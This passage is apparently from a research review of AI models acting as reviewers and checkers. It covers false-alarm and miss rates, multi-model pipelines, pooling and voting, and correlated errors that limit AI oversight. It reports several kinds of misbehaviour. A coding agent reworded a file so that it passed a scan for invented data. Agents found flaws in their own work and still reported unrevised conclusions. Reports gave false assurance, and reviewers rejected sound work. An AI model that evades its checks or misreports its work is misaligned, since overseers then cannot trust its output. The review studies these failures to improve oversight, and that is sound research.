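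The gap between providers also depends largely on Opus 4.7, whose two configurations raised 15 of Anthropic's 21 false alarms. Without them, Anthropic's models have 6 false alarms in 288 checks, compared with 3 in 480 for the other providers' models, a difference that could be chance (p is about 0.09 if the checks are independent). GPT-5 raised all three of the other providers' false alarms, giving it a higher rate than Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.6. The other four models from those providers reported almost no contradictions when the document was split, so they had little opportunity to raise a false alarm.

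Many of the d' values are too uncertain to interpret. Gemini's is based on three hits, and a single false alarm would have cut it from 0.55 to 0.14. The three models that reported nothing have a d' of −0.17 only because the correction gives them a hit rate of 0.5 ÷ 161 and a false-alarm rate of 0.5 ÷ 97. The false-alarm rate is larger because there were fewer clean checks, and with equal numbers d' would be zero. Fukui doesn't interpret the criterion for models with a negative d', but most of the positive values are uncertain too. Of those six, only the value for Opus 4.7 with reasoning on has a rough 95% interval that excludes zero.

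Fukui also devised this analysis after seeing the results, and labels it post hoc. He had registered the false-alarm rate as a measure, but not the division into sensitivity and criterion.

Other experiments support part of his argument. Dong and colleagues moved the criterion of several models by altering their internal activations, and then trained copies to behave the same way, without a significant change in sensitivity. So a developer could in principle make a model more likely to report defects without making it better at recognising them. But when Dong and colleagues trained models on correct answers, sensitivity improved and the criterion moved as well, so reducing misses doesn't have to increase false alarms. They also found that two same-sized releases of Mistral-Small-24B had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10 on their own test, so large shifts between releases of a model can happen outside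 Anthropic too.

Anthropic's models also do not always raise more false alarms than other developers' models. In the restaurant experiment, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 wrongly rejected 22% and 26% of good recommendations when there was no account of the checking, compared with 37% to 58% for three open-weight models from other developers. Opus 4.7 probably reported more readily than the other models in Fukui's split reviews, but the evidence that alignment training caused this is weak.

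### One-sidedness in the private notes

A high criterion could mean that a model noticed a defect and decided not to report it. Fukui looks for this in agents' private answers to side questions, and his main example is an Opus 4.7 run on the software licence. The integrated report flagged none of the four planted contradictions, and the group's closing remarks praised the contract's craft. But in the private answers, one agent called the contract "not balanced" and another described terms in several sections that all favoured the same party.

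Fukui concludes that the agents recognised the defect but gave it no weight. He compares this to anosodiaphoria, a neurological condition in which patients acknowledge a disability but are indifferent to it. He presents this as an analogy and doesn't claim to know what causes the behaviour.

But noticing that a contract is one-sided is different from noticing that it contradicts itself. A contract can favour one party in every clause and still be consistent. In the planted conflict over indemnity, the cap protects the supplier, but the uncapped exception for data breaches exposes it. An agent that sees all the terms as favouring one party may have overlooked that exception. The conflict over whether termination disputes go to arbitration or to a Tokyo court has little to do with which party the contract favours.

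In the quoted notes, the agents mention the cap but never compare it with the exception. The notes are good evidence that the agents noticed an imbalance, which a client would probably want to know about, but much weaker evidence that they noticed any of the four contradictions. If agents describe the same imbalance in the clean version of the licence, their notes are about the contract's ordinary terms and not the planted conflicts.

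### Trying to count false assurances

Fukui also tried to measure how often a report gave false assurance, meaning that it affirmed something was sound when the run had missed a defect in it. He wrote three versions of a prompt for a model judge and compared its verdicts with a set he had coded by hand. The judge's precision ranged from about 17% to 50%, so at least half of the cases it flagged were not false assurances.

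A keyword search didn't work either, because phrases such as "looks good" and "resolved" often referred to something harmless. One model produced dozens of these phrases in a single run, mostly about matters such as the choice of an arbitration seat, where agreement was reasonable.

Fukui argues that no scorer can detect false assurance from the report alone, because false assurance depends on what the run missed and what a competent reviewer would have flagged. This explains well why the keyword search failed. A judge might do better with a narrower question, such as whether the report calls the indemnity terms consistent. Fukui is also reluctant to treat human coders as the ground truth, since they might share the judge's blind spots, yet the 17–50% range depends on answers he coded by hand.

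*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examines AI reviews of the instruction files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. One file referred to a folder that didn't exist. A human reviewer objected, while the AI reviewer OpenCode listed the folder structure as a strength. This is a clear miss, but it is one of three cases checked by hand, and they don't show how often AI reviewers miss defects.

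### Precision in real use

Deployed tools have no answer key, so their developers often use users' reactions instead. Anthropic reports that its engineers mark less than 1% of Code Review's findings as incorrect. That could mean that precision is above 99% or that engineers rarely mark anything.

A reviewer's rating can depend heavily on whether it is calculated from all comments or only those users rated. In the public trial of OpenAIReview, users disliked about 1% of all its comments, but 41% of the comments they voted on. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that over 80% of reactions to OpenAI's internal code reviewer were positive. That is a share of the reactions developers gave, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's figure, which is a share of all findings.

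A dislike doesn't always mean that a comment is wrong. The disliked OpenAIReview comments that Nguyen and colleagues counted as false alarms make up only about 16% of all comments with a vote. Their sorting model attributed another 17.3% of the dislikes to trivial points, 15.2% to unreasonable requests for detail, and 22.3% to authors dismissing correct comments.

Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, studied developers' replies to CodeRabbit, a widely used code review tool. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments they replied to, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%. In 43.3% of the rejections, the reason was that the supposed defect didn't exist. That makes 7,570 false alarms, or 24% of the comments with replies. Many of the other rejections concerned valid suggestions that went against a deliberate shortcut or a developer's preference. (GPT-5.1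 sorted nearly all the replies, after showing substantial agreement with people on a sample of 297.)

Only 31,073 of 332,693 CodeRabbit comments had a reply. If developers tend to fix real defects without replying and reply when they disagree, the 24% overstates the share of false alarms among all comments.

Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, included comments without replies and got a much more favourable result. They counted 37,512 of 53,086 comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex (71%) as useful because a person had marked the discussion as resolved or said the problem was fixed. But people also use the "resolve" button to dismiss comments. OpenAIReview's users resolved 41% of the comments they disliked and 24% of those they liked, so people may have dismissed some of the comments counted as useful.

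Code changes are an imperfect measure too, because developers ignore advice for many reasons. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that 60% of valid human comments led to changes, compared with 0.9% to 19.2% of valid AI comments, depending on the tool.

False alarms often come from missing context. CodeRabbit once warned that a web page could get stuck in an endless loop while loading more results, but the server already decided when to stop. In a developer survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 32% attributed incorrect AI comments to the AI's lack of unwritten project knowledge, and 28% to its lack of code or documentation outside the proposed change. Giving the reviewer that material could help it tell real defects from false alarms, whereas a stricter threshold would remove some correct findings too.

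Experts who check findings directly provide better evidence. The 83.2% precision in *To Err Is Human* comes from people examining every finding in 60 papers. However, these people were the study's own authors, they examined only papers in which the checker had flagged a potentially serious mistake, and a second model had already removed suspected false alarms. The checker was less reliable at judging how serious a mistake was. People rated 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes as potentially serious, and the checker had rated only 62 of those 86 as potentially serious.

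*One note in three* (2026) covers AI scribes, which write clinical notes. Its findings passed a model-based verification step before clinicians checked two samples of them. The clinicians upheld 20 of 21 findings in the first sample and 12 of 12 in the second. Because the samples are small, the lower bounds of the 95% intervals are about 77% and 76%. A physician among the authors did most of the checking, but an independent clinician judged the second sample.

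These results are encouraging for narrow kinds of error after a verification step. They don't show how precise the reviewer would be without that step, or on documents with far fewer errors. The AI papers were a favourable setting for precision, because the checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the 2,500 it examined.

### When defects are rare

A formula gives the drop in precision when defects are rare. If p is the share of checks in which there really is a defect, then

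precision = p × hit rate ÷ [p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate]

Suppose Opus 4.7, with reasoning on and the document split, makes 1,000 checks for possible contradictions. Its uncorrected hit rate is 26.25% and its false-alarm rate is 9.375%.

| Real contradictions in 1,000 checks | Found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 131 | 47 | 74% |
| 100 | 26 | 84 | 24% |
| 10 | 2.6 | 93 | 3% |

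With ten real contradictions, a lawyer would have to examine about 95 findings from Opus 4.7 to confirm two or three, and would still miss the other seven or eight. Sonnet 4.5, with its higher threshold, would raise only about ten false alarms but find fewer than one contradiction on average. Its precision would be about 5%, higher than Opus 4.7's, even though it is almost useless for finding contradictions.

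Raising the threshold after the review, by discarding low-confidence findings, works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. In the restaurant experiment, Gemma 3 27B averaged 75.6 out of 100 in confidence when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 91.3 when it correctly accepted one. For Qwen3-Next-80B, the averages were 94.4 and 94.9, so a confidence cutoff would remove very few of its mistakes.

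The best threshold also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Chen and colleagues calculate the trade-off for 1,000 recommendations, half of them bad. Adding a detailed account of the checking prevents seven misses but causes 105 more false alarms, so the account is worth adding only if a miss is at least 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. If only ten of the 1,000 were bad, the same error rates would mean 0.14 fewer misses and 208 more false alarms, and a miss would have to be about 1,500 times as harmful.

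## Passing work from one model to the next

Adding a stage to a chain of models can raise or lower the number of defects reported to the reader. A stage that rechecks the work can catch a defect that all earlier stages missed, but a stage that edits the report can drop a correct finding from an earlier stage.

### Two calculations

Suppose two reviewers each find 70% of the defects in a contract, and both read the contract itself. The first misses 30%. If the second is as likely to find those defects as any others, it misses 30% of them, so the share that both miss is

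0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 9%

A third reviewer of the same quality would cut this to 2.7%. But defects that one reviewer has missed are probably harder than average. If the second reviewer finds only 35% of them, the two together miss 0.3 × 0.65 = 19.5%, and if it misses exactly the same defects as the first, they still miss 30%. (Kwon's test of a second pass over eight code files was too small to settle how much it helps.)

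Now suppose one reviewer finds 70% of the defects, and two editors revise its report without reading the contract. Each editor keeps 80% of the correct findings it receives. The share of defects that reach the reader is

0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.448, or about 45%

Even a reviewer that found every defect would deliver only 64% of them through these two editors.

Editors can still be worth having, because they also remove false alarms. The earlier reviewer had seven correct findings and five false alarms. If two editors in turn each keep 80% of the correct findings they receive but only 40% of the false alarms, the reader gets about 4.5 correct findings and 0.8 false alarms, and precision rises from 58% to 85%. Extra checks, by contrast, add false alarms. If a document must pass two independent checks, and each wrongly rejects 10% of sound documents, together they would reject 19% of sound documents.

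A finding can get lost even when one agent does all the work. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (Zhou, 2026) cites a study of 800 agent runs on research tasks. In the most common failure, which occurred in 82.5% of the analyses, the agent identified a flaw while reviewing its own work but reported the conclusion unrevised.

### Automatic tests followed by a reviewing model

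Zhou's own pipeline analyses data from an X-ray satellite and writes the software tools it needs. A new tool must first pass a set of automatic checks. For example, these run the tool's tests twice to see whether they give the same result, and scan for 35 phrases that often accompany invented values. Another model, from a different provider than the model that wrote the tool, then reviews the code.

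To measure what these checks catch, Zhou planted 65 defects in copies of the toolkit. They included invented values, a flipped sign and tests that could never fail. Another 69 changes had no planted defect.

| | Planted defects | Changes without a planted defect |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks rejected | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol then rejected | 46 | 40 |
| Passed both | 1 | 29 |
| Total | 65 | 69 |

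The one defect that got through was a test that checked nothing. GPT-5.6 Sol approved the package in this run but rejected it in two others, so the approval was partly due to chance.

The automatic checks missed 72% of the defects and the model missed 2% of what they let through, so almost nothing passed both. But the checks and the model could catch many of the same defects. When Zhou switched off two of the automatic checks, one at a time, the model caught every defect that the disabled check would have stopped. When Zhou switched off the model instead, 46 defects got into the toolkit.

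The choice of defects also affects how the credit is divided between the automatic checks and the model. Zhou designed six of the defects so that the automatic checks couldn't detect them. Another 11 were errors that a reviewing model had already objected to during real use, which favours the model. Without those 11, it would still have caught 35 of the 36 defects that reached it.

GPT-5.6 Sol rejected 58% of the changes without a planted defect, so it would be expected to reject many defective ones even without finding the defect. To check for this, Zhou had a language model read the reasons given for the 46 rejections of defective changes, and GPT-5.6 Sol had named the planted defect in 44 of them. When it rejected changes without a planted defect, it mostly objected that the tests were incomplete, and Zhou says that most such objections pointed to real weaknesses. Because these changes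 still had some defects of their own, the 58% overstates how often GPT-5.6 Sol rejected a change without good reason.

These rejections still take time and sometimes prevent the tool from being accepted, because the writing agent gets only five submissions. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to write the same tool in ten trials, and in three of them it ran out of submissions with an objection from the reviewer still open.

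Zhou also compared eight models from five providers as the reviewer. They caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that reached them and rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 controls. The three GPT models caught the most defects and rejected the most controls. Zhou chose the one that caught 46 defects and rejected 40 controls, which makes sense if a rejection leads to one resubmission and a bad tool could spoil many later analyses. It would suit a busy human team less well, because if one change in ten were defective, only about 16% of its rejections would be of defective changes.

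The scan for suspicious phrases had a different weakness, since a file could pass it after a change in wording alone. In one session, the coding agent added a test with hand-picked data, and the scan rejected the file because it contained the word "synthetic". The agent reworded the text, and the file passed with the data still in it, though the data may have been harmless.

### Programs written for known defects

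*Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (Nam, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compares conventional programs with a language model on the same planted defects. The paper's toolkit runs a check after each stage of writing a medical paper and stops if the check fails. One program adds up the patients excluded at each step and compares the result with the final sample. Another looks for claims about prognosis in a study that measured patients only once.

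The programs found all 27 defects and flagged none of them in the clean versions. A model with a single general prompt found 11, but Nam and colleagues don't report how many false alarms it raised.

Developers wrote the programs to catch kinds of error they had already seen, and the test planted errors of those kinds, so the programs were bound to do well. For each defect, Nam and colleagues ran the program meant to find it and recorded whether it gave the right error code. This is a sensible way to confirm that a program works, but it can't show how many errors in a real manuscript fall outside all the programs' rules. Nam and colleagues also made the 27 defects from only 17 kinds of edit, repeating some across three manuscripts.

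The model had a harder job. It read only the prose, but five defects were in the analysis code and two were in the reference file. Nine more were breaches of style rules, such as too many dashes, which a general reviewer has no reason to report as errors. The model found nine of the remaining 11. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gap comes from what the model was given, and they ran it only once.

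A developer should still use a program wherever a rule settles the question. A program that adds up a fee table gives the same answer every time, whereas the GPT reviewers in Zhou's test sometimes gave different verdicts on the same submission. Programs can also contain wrong assumptions. One of Nam's programs wrongly flagged a diabetes study because it was written to assume that the first table would group patients by exposure, and the study had grouped them by outcome.

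### Inspecting an analysis or redoing it

Most reviewers read a finished piece of work and look for a step that fails. An alternative is to give a second agent the question and the evidence but not the answer, let it work out its own answer, and compare the two.

Suppose an analysis of the software licence says that the supplier's liability for a data breach is capped at 200%, and quotes section 3. An inspector who checks the quotation will find it accurate. But an agent given the whole contract and asked "What is the supplier's maximum liability for a data breach?" may find the exception in section 7 and answer that there is no maximum. Because the two answers disagree, someone has to look again.

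*VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses this method to build test questions from company filings, court records and similar sources. One agent writes a reference analysis. A second agent receives the evidence and a description of each required result, but not its value, and derives the results independently. A third compares the two analyses and traces every difference to its cause.

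Chen's group tested whether inspection would have been enough to catch 133 defects that this comparison had exposed, 56 in finance and 77 in law. They gave the unrepaired analyses to one inspector and then to a second, who also saw the first one's report. Both inspectors used GPT-5.6 Sol, the main model in the original process, and each had the same budget as the agent that had redone the work.

| Result of inspection | Defects | Share |
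|---|---|---|
| At least one inspector identified the defect | 76 | 57% |
| An inspector questioned the right item for the wrong reason | 15 | 11% |
| Neither inspector noticed | 42 | 32% |

Of the 42 defects that the inspectors missed entirely, 29 changed the main conclusion when repaired. The inspectors found most of the numerical errors and missing evidence. They did worst on defects where the analysis was consistent but the evidence also supported another reasonable answer, missing 16 of 28. An inspector who follows such an argument step by step finds nothing wrong, but an agent that starts from the evidence may reach the other answer.

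The sample contains only defects found by redoing the work, so redoing it automatically scores 100%. Inspection would have scored 100% if Chen's group had started with defects that inspectors had found. The 57% therefore isn't the inspectors' recall on all defects, and the study can't show which method finds more. It does show that redoing an analysis can expose many serious errors that two inspections miss.

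Redoing the work can also miss errors if both agents receive the same incomplete evidence. An agent that gets only section 3 of the licence will confirm the cap. Similarly, on a VADE question about a bank, the second agent reproduced the answer, but a source it had not received supported another valid answer. Chen and colleagues also had two people with finance backgrounds review 186 finished finance tasks, and 12 of these had substantive problems that every automated step had missed.

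### What the checker hears about the draft

How carefully a reviewer checks can depend on what it is told about the earlier stage. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested this in October 2026 with short financial briefs. Each brief gave three figures for each of three companies, and some had one wrong figure. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so checking a whole brief took nine lookups.

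According to the prompt, each lookup took 3 minutes, and a wrong figure that reached the client meant 10 hours of lost time. Checking every line therefore took 27 minutes and was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error (27 ÷ 600 = 0.045).

In 40 of the reviews, the true error rate was 30% but the prompt gave it as 3%. The reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of them, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. When the prompt gave the true rate for the same drafts, the reviewer always checked, and no wrong figure got through. Using the values given in the prompt, the false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft and caused 135 minutes of later damage.

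Sonnet 5.5 made a reasonable choice between skipping the check and doing it in full, but based it on a false number. At 3%, skipping the check loses an expected 0.03 × 600 = 18 minutes, less than the 27 minutes a full check takes. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure.

The reviewer could have done better with a partial check. In a separate test on defective drafts, Lijo fixed the number of lookups. The reviewer caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. At a 3% error rate, one lookup would reduce the expected time lost to 3 + 0.03 × 0.68 × 600, or about 15 minutes. But when the reviewer was free to choose, it almost always checked nothing or everything.

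Warning the reviewer about the claim did little. In another 40 reviews, the prompt again gave the 3% error rate but also told the reviewer to treat claims about past performance as unverified. In 26 of them, the reviewer called the rate unverified and then checked nothing, and wrong figures got through in 17.5% of the briefs. Leaving the claim out would probably work better than warning against it. Besides a false error rate, a chain can also pass on a false statement that a check has passed.

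Lijo also compared Sonnet 5.5 working alone with a chain in which the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote the brief and Sonnet 5.5 reviewed it. Neither arrangement let an error through in 20 sets of filings, but the chain cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long. Haiku made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs, so the reviewer had nothing to catch. The reviewer might have been worth the cost with a less accurate drafter, but this comparison can't show how often.

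### Models that review their own work

In some chains, the same model writes a text and then checks it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested whether models overlook errors in their own output that they would correct in someone else's. It kept the error the same and changed only whether the text appeared as the model's own output or came from outside.

Most of the models corrected their own errors much less often. The shortfall, which the benchmark calls a blind spot, was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), it averaged 64.5% over 14 open models, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. The models could evidently recognise many of these errors but didn't do so without the added word. Newer models may behave differently.

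An explicit request for a review may have much the same effect as that "Wait". In *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of its own work, a mix of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, with 150 planted errors. It reviewed them either in the session where it had written them or in a fresh one without the earlier conversation. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) added models from other developers as reviewers.

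| Reviewer | F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh session | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, same session | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, second review in the same session | 21.7% |

Only the second review in the same session differed significantly from the review in a fresh session. An earlier version of Song's work had reported that a fresh session also did better than a single review in the same session, but that advantage came from the first of three runs and disappeared in the average. So a second review works better in a fresh session than in the old one, but there is little evidence here that a fresh session improves the first review.

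Results differed by kind of work, which the overall scores don't show. On tutorials, the other developers' models scored 30% to 42% in every arrangement, while Opus 4.6 scored 17% to 25%. On code, Opus 4.6 in a fresh session scored higher than all of those models. Song gives no margins of error for these smaller groups.

The experiment is a weak test of the blind spot, because Opus 4.6 inserted the errors later in separate sessions rather than making them while writing. The scoring may also have put the fresh session at a disadvantage. The documents were in Korean and the scorer matched keywords, but in the first run the fresh session wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English.

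In Zhou's pipeline, GPT-5.6 Sol rejected 2.8 submissions per trial when GPT-5.6 Terra wrote the tool. It rejected the same number when GLM-5.3 wrote it, and fewer when Claude Sonnet 5 or DeepSeek V4 Flash did. These results show no sign that Sol was more lenient with a model from its own family, although Terra wrote the tool in only five trials.

Song's results also bear on the assumption behind 0.3 × 0.3, which is that the models' misses are independent. In the first run, Opus 4.6 in a fresh session found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If their misses were independent, they would have found about 96 between them. They found 85, so even models from different developers tended to miss the same errors. Multiplying miss rates will therefore probably overstate a pipeline's reliability.

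### Documents that models edit again and again

The 80% that each editor kept in the opening calculation was an assumption. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured something similar for whole documents. They gave a model an editing task and then, in a new session, the task that reverses it. For example, the model might split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merge them back in date order. A perfect editor would end up with the original ledger.

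They tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including recipes, subtitles and computer code. Each test had ten such round trips, or 20 edits. A program written for each field compared the result with the original and gave it a score out of 100. The last column of the table shows what the score would be if every round trip lost the same share as the first.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits | At a constant rate of loss |
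|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 56 |

These three models, the best of the 19, lost about 25 points on average, while the average loss across all 19 was about 50. The damage built up more slowly than simple multiplication predicts, perhaps because the parts that break easily break early. But it kept building, and GPT-5.4's score fell below 60 when Laban and colleagues continued to 100 edits.

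Most of the loss came from a few large failures. Round trips that lost at least 10 points accounted for more than 80% of each of these models' total loss. By the end, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT-5.4's had included at least one such failure. A user could therefore check the first few edits, find them nearly perfect, and still end up with a badly damaged document.

The weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly altered it. An altered amount in a contract may be harder to spot than a missing clause, since the document still has all its parts. The models also did more damage to longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. Giving four of the models basic tools for reading and writing files and running code lowered their final scores by about six points on average.

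These tasks required models to reorganise documents, which is riskier than commenting on them. Models have also been improving quickly. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored only 14.7 after 20 edits. On Python code, 17 of the 19 models already preserved the content almost perfectly.

Still, there is little reason to let each stage of a review pipeline rewrite the document or the earlier findings. Each stage can add its comments to a list and mark the findings it rejects, with a reason. A conventional program can then confirm that the source text hasn't changed, and a person can recover a correct finding that a later stage rejected.

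## Several models reading the same document

Models that read a document in parallel can't pass mistakes to one another. But someone has to merge their findings into one report, and the merging rule affects both recall and the number of false alarms.

### Pooling, voting and adjudication

Pooling keeps every finding that any model reports. Voting keeps a finding only if enough models report it, usually a majority. In adjudication, another model or a person examines each finding and decides whether to keep it.

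Suppose three reviewers work independently, and each has a 10% chance of reporting a conflict between two compatible clauses. The table compares the rules when each reviewer finds 70% of the real conflicts and when each finds 40%.

| Rule | Recall, if each finds 70% | Recall, if each finds 40% | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 70% | 40% | 10% |
| Pooling | 97% | 78% | 27% |
| Two of three must agree | 78% | 35% | 3% |
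| All three must agree | 34% | 6% | 0.1% |

A majority vote raises recall on defects that each reviewer usually finds but lowers it on defects that each usually misses. The lower recall is a serious drawback because people mostly add reviewers to catch the hard defects. Voting on free-text reports also requires someone to recognize when differently worded findings describe the same defect.

Adjudication has no such formula, because the result depends on the adjudicator. An adjudicator can keep a correct finding that only one model reported, but it can't add a defect that every reviewer missed. It probably needs the document as well as the findings. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, a panel of three models compared reviews with an answer key, and for 34.9% of the errors it also had to look at the reviewed paper, mostly because the models were unsure rather than because they disagreed.

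In *One note in three*, a panel of models removed about nine in ten of the findings it received. Claude Opus 5 produced 13,678 possible findings about clinical notes and rated 5,898 of them important enough to check. Two models from different families then tried to refute each of those 5,898. They agreed to reject 4,663 and to keep 423. They split on the other 812, and a tie-break kept 195 of those, which left 618 findings. One of the two models was Opus 5 itself, and it rejected its own findings more often than the other model did (90.6% against 81.3%). Clinicians upheld nearly all the surviving findings they checked, but that can't show how many real errors the panel removed.

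### The 100-error benchmark

Paul Litvak tested pooling in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* with 100 planted errors, ten in each of ten open-access psychology papers. The errors came from a list of 62 types, ranging from statistical mistakes to unsupported causal claims. General models found almost every error in the first set, so Litvak made a harder set by deleting text as well as altering it. One deletion removed a statistical transformation that a paper's meta-analysis required, and another removed the sentence explaining how a different paper's main outcome was calculated.

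| System | Errors found | Comments on the ten papers | Cost per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.042 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | $0.045 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60 | 421 | $0.022 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.030 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 | $0.042 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | about $8.77 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 56 | 278 | $0.057 |
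| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 | $0.077 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.007 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 | $0.001 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | subscription |

Pooling the general models raised the total to 91 errors, and adding the two commercial tools raised it only to 93. One of those tools, Refine.ink, found more of the errors that the best single model missed than any other system did, but it costs about 200 times as much per error found as GPT-5.5.

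Litvak didn't measure false positives, so it's unknown how much of a reader's time pooling would waste, but the comment counts give a rough idea. The 11 systems together wrote 3,641 comments, including duplicates, or about 364 per paper. GPT-5.5 alone wrote about 51 per paper. Someone using the pooled comments would have to sort through about seven times as many to find 22 more errors than GPT-5.5 found alone.

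The 93 may also be somewhat inflated. A model judged whether each comment matched a planted error, and Litvak only spot-checked its decisions. Lenient judging inflates the scores of long reports most, and the pooled report is by far the longest.

Litvak reran the general models three times and found no additional errors, but didn't try different settings for the randomness of their output. By contrast, detection of planted contradictions kept rising as Teo and colleagues combined more reviews from the same system, up to six, and the second review usually added the most.

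*SWR-Bench* (2025) measured false alarms as well, on 1,000 proposed code changes, half of which had problems that human reviewers had asked the author to fix. One review by Gemini 2.5 Flash found 13.9% of these problems. When the same model reviewed the code ten times and a further call merged the reports, recall rose to 30.4%. Precision stayed at about 17%, so the merged report contained roughly twice as many correct findings and twice as many false alarms. (The benchmark counts any comment outside its key as false, so the true precision is probably higher.)

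Repeated runs help most when the model finds different things each time. In *SWR-Bench*, five runs of one model agreed on only 27 of about 950 known problems. The runs also need to be in separate sessions, since a second review in the same session lowered precision from 26.2% to 21.0% in Song's test.

### The errors that every system missed

All seven errors that escaped the whole pool in Litvak's test were deletions. One paper, for example, had lost its statements about pre-registration and about reporting all measures and exclusions. A careful referee would ask whether the authors had left out any results, but no system did. (AbsenceBench found that models struggle to identify missing text even with the original in front of them.)

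If the 11 systems had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing the same one would be the product of their miss rates:

0.29 × 0.34 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.41 × 0.43 × 0.44 × 0.48 × 0.58 × 0.64 × 0.70 ≈ 0.00015

Out of 100 errors, about 0.015 should then have escaped every system. The actual number was more than 400 times as high.

Differences in how hard the errors are to find are enough to explain this result, so it doesn't prove that the models resemble each other. Suppose no current system could find seven of the errors, and the systems found or missed the other 93 independently. The pool would then almost certainly miss exactly seven.

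Similar training may still add to it. Two of the models appear twice with different reasoning settings, and the commercial tools may run on the same general models. Some of the seven deletions also may not have been clear errors, since nobody checked the whole key by hand.

The benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues has a similar gap. With OpenAIReview, the best of six models found 71.6% of the planted errors and all six together found 83.3%, a gain of 11.7 points (95% interval 8.1 to 15.1). If the models had missed errors independently, together they would have missed only 0.7%, but they missed 16.7%. The audit of this benchmark judged 17.5% of its sample invalid or ambiguous, so some of the errors that no model found may not have been errors.

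A model that does well alone can add very little to a pool of models. Claude Opus 4.7 had the second-highest recall of the six models, but it flagged only 0.73 paragraphs per paper that no other model flagged, compared with 6.36 for GPT-5.5.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Most research on shared mistakes uses questions with known answers instead of document reviews. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied cases where two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. Across 71 models, both gave the same wrong answer in 60% of these cases, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In a second dataset with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

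More accurate models agreed more in their mistakes. In the 71-model dataset, two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 percentage points more often, while coming from the same company added only about two points. In the other dataset, sharing a company mattered slightly more than accuracy. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, using a measure that adjusts for chance agreement.

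When models review a document for defects, whether they fail on the same items matters more than whether they give the same wrong answer. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The task is similar to comparing two contract clauses.

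All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independence predicts fewer than one. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.391. By the same design-effect formula that applies to repeated runs, the number of independent judges that the panel is worth is

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

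Kohli also sorted the items by how much people disagreed about them, to estimate how much shared difficulty contributed to the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Difficulty measured this way explained only 7% to 14% of the gap. The method probably understates the role of difficulty, because an item can be easy for people and hard for every model.

On the items that all nine models got wrong, about half of the wrong answers were claims of a contradiction that most people didn't see. If AI reviewers do the same when they read contracts, a vote won't remove the false alarms, because all the models will raise the same ones.

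More recent models don't seem to be more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Errors by leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, almost the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07.

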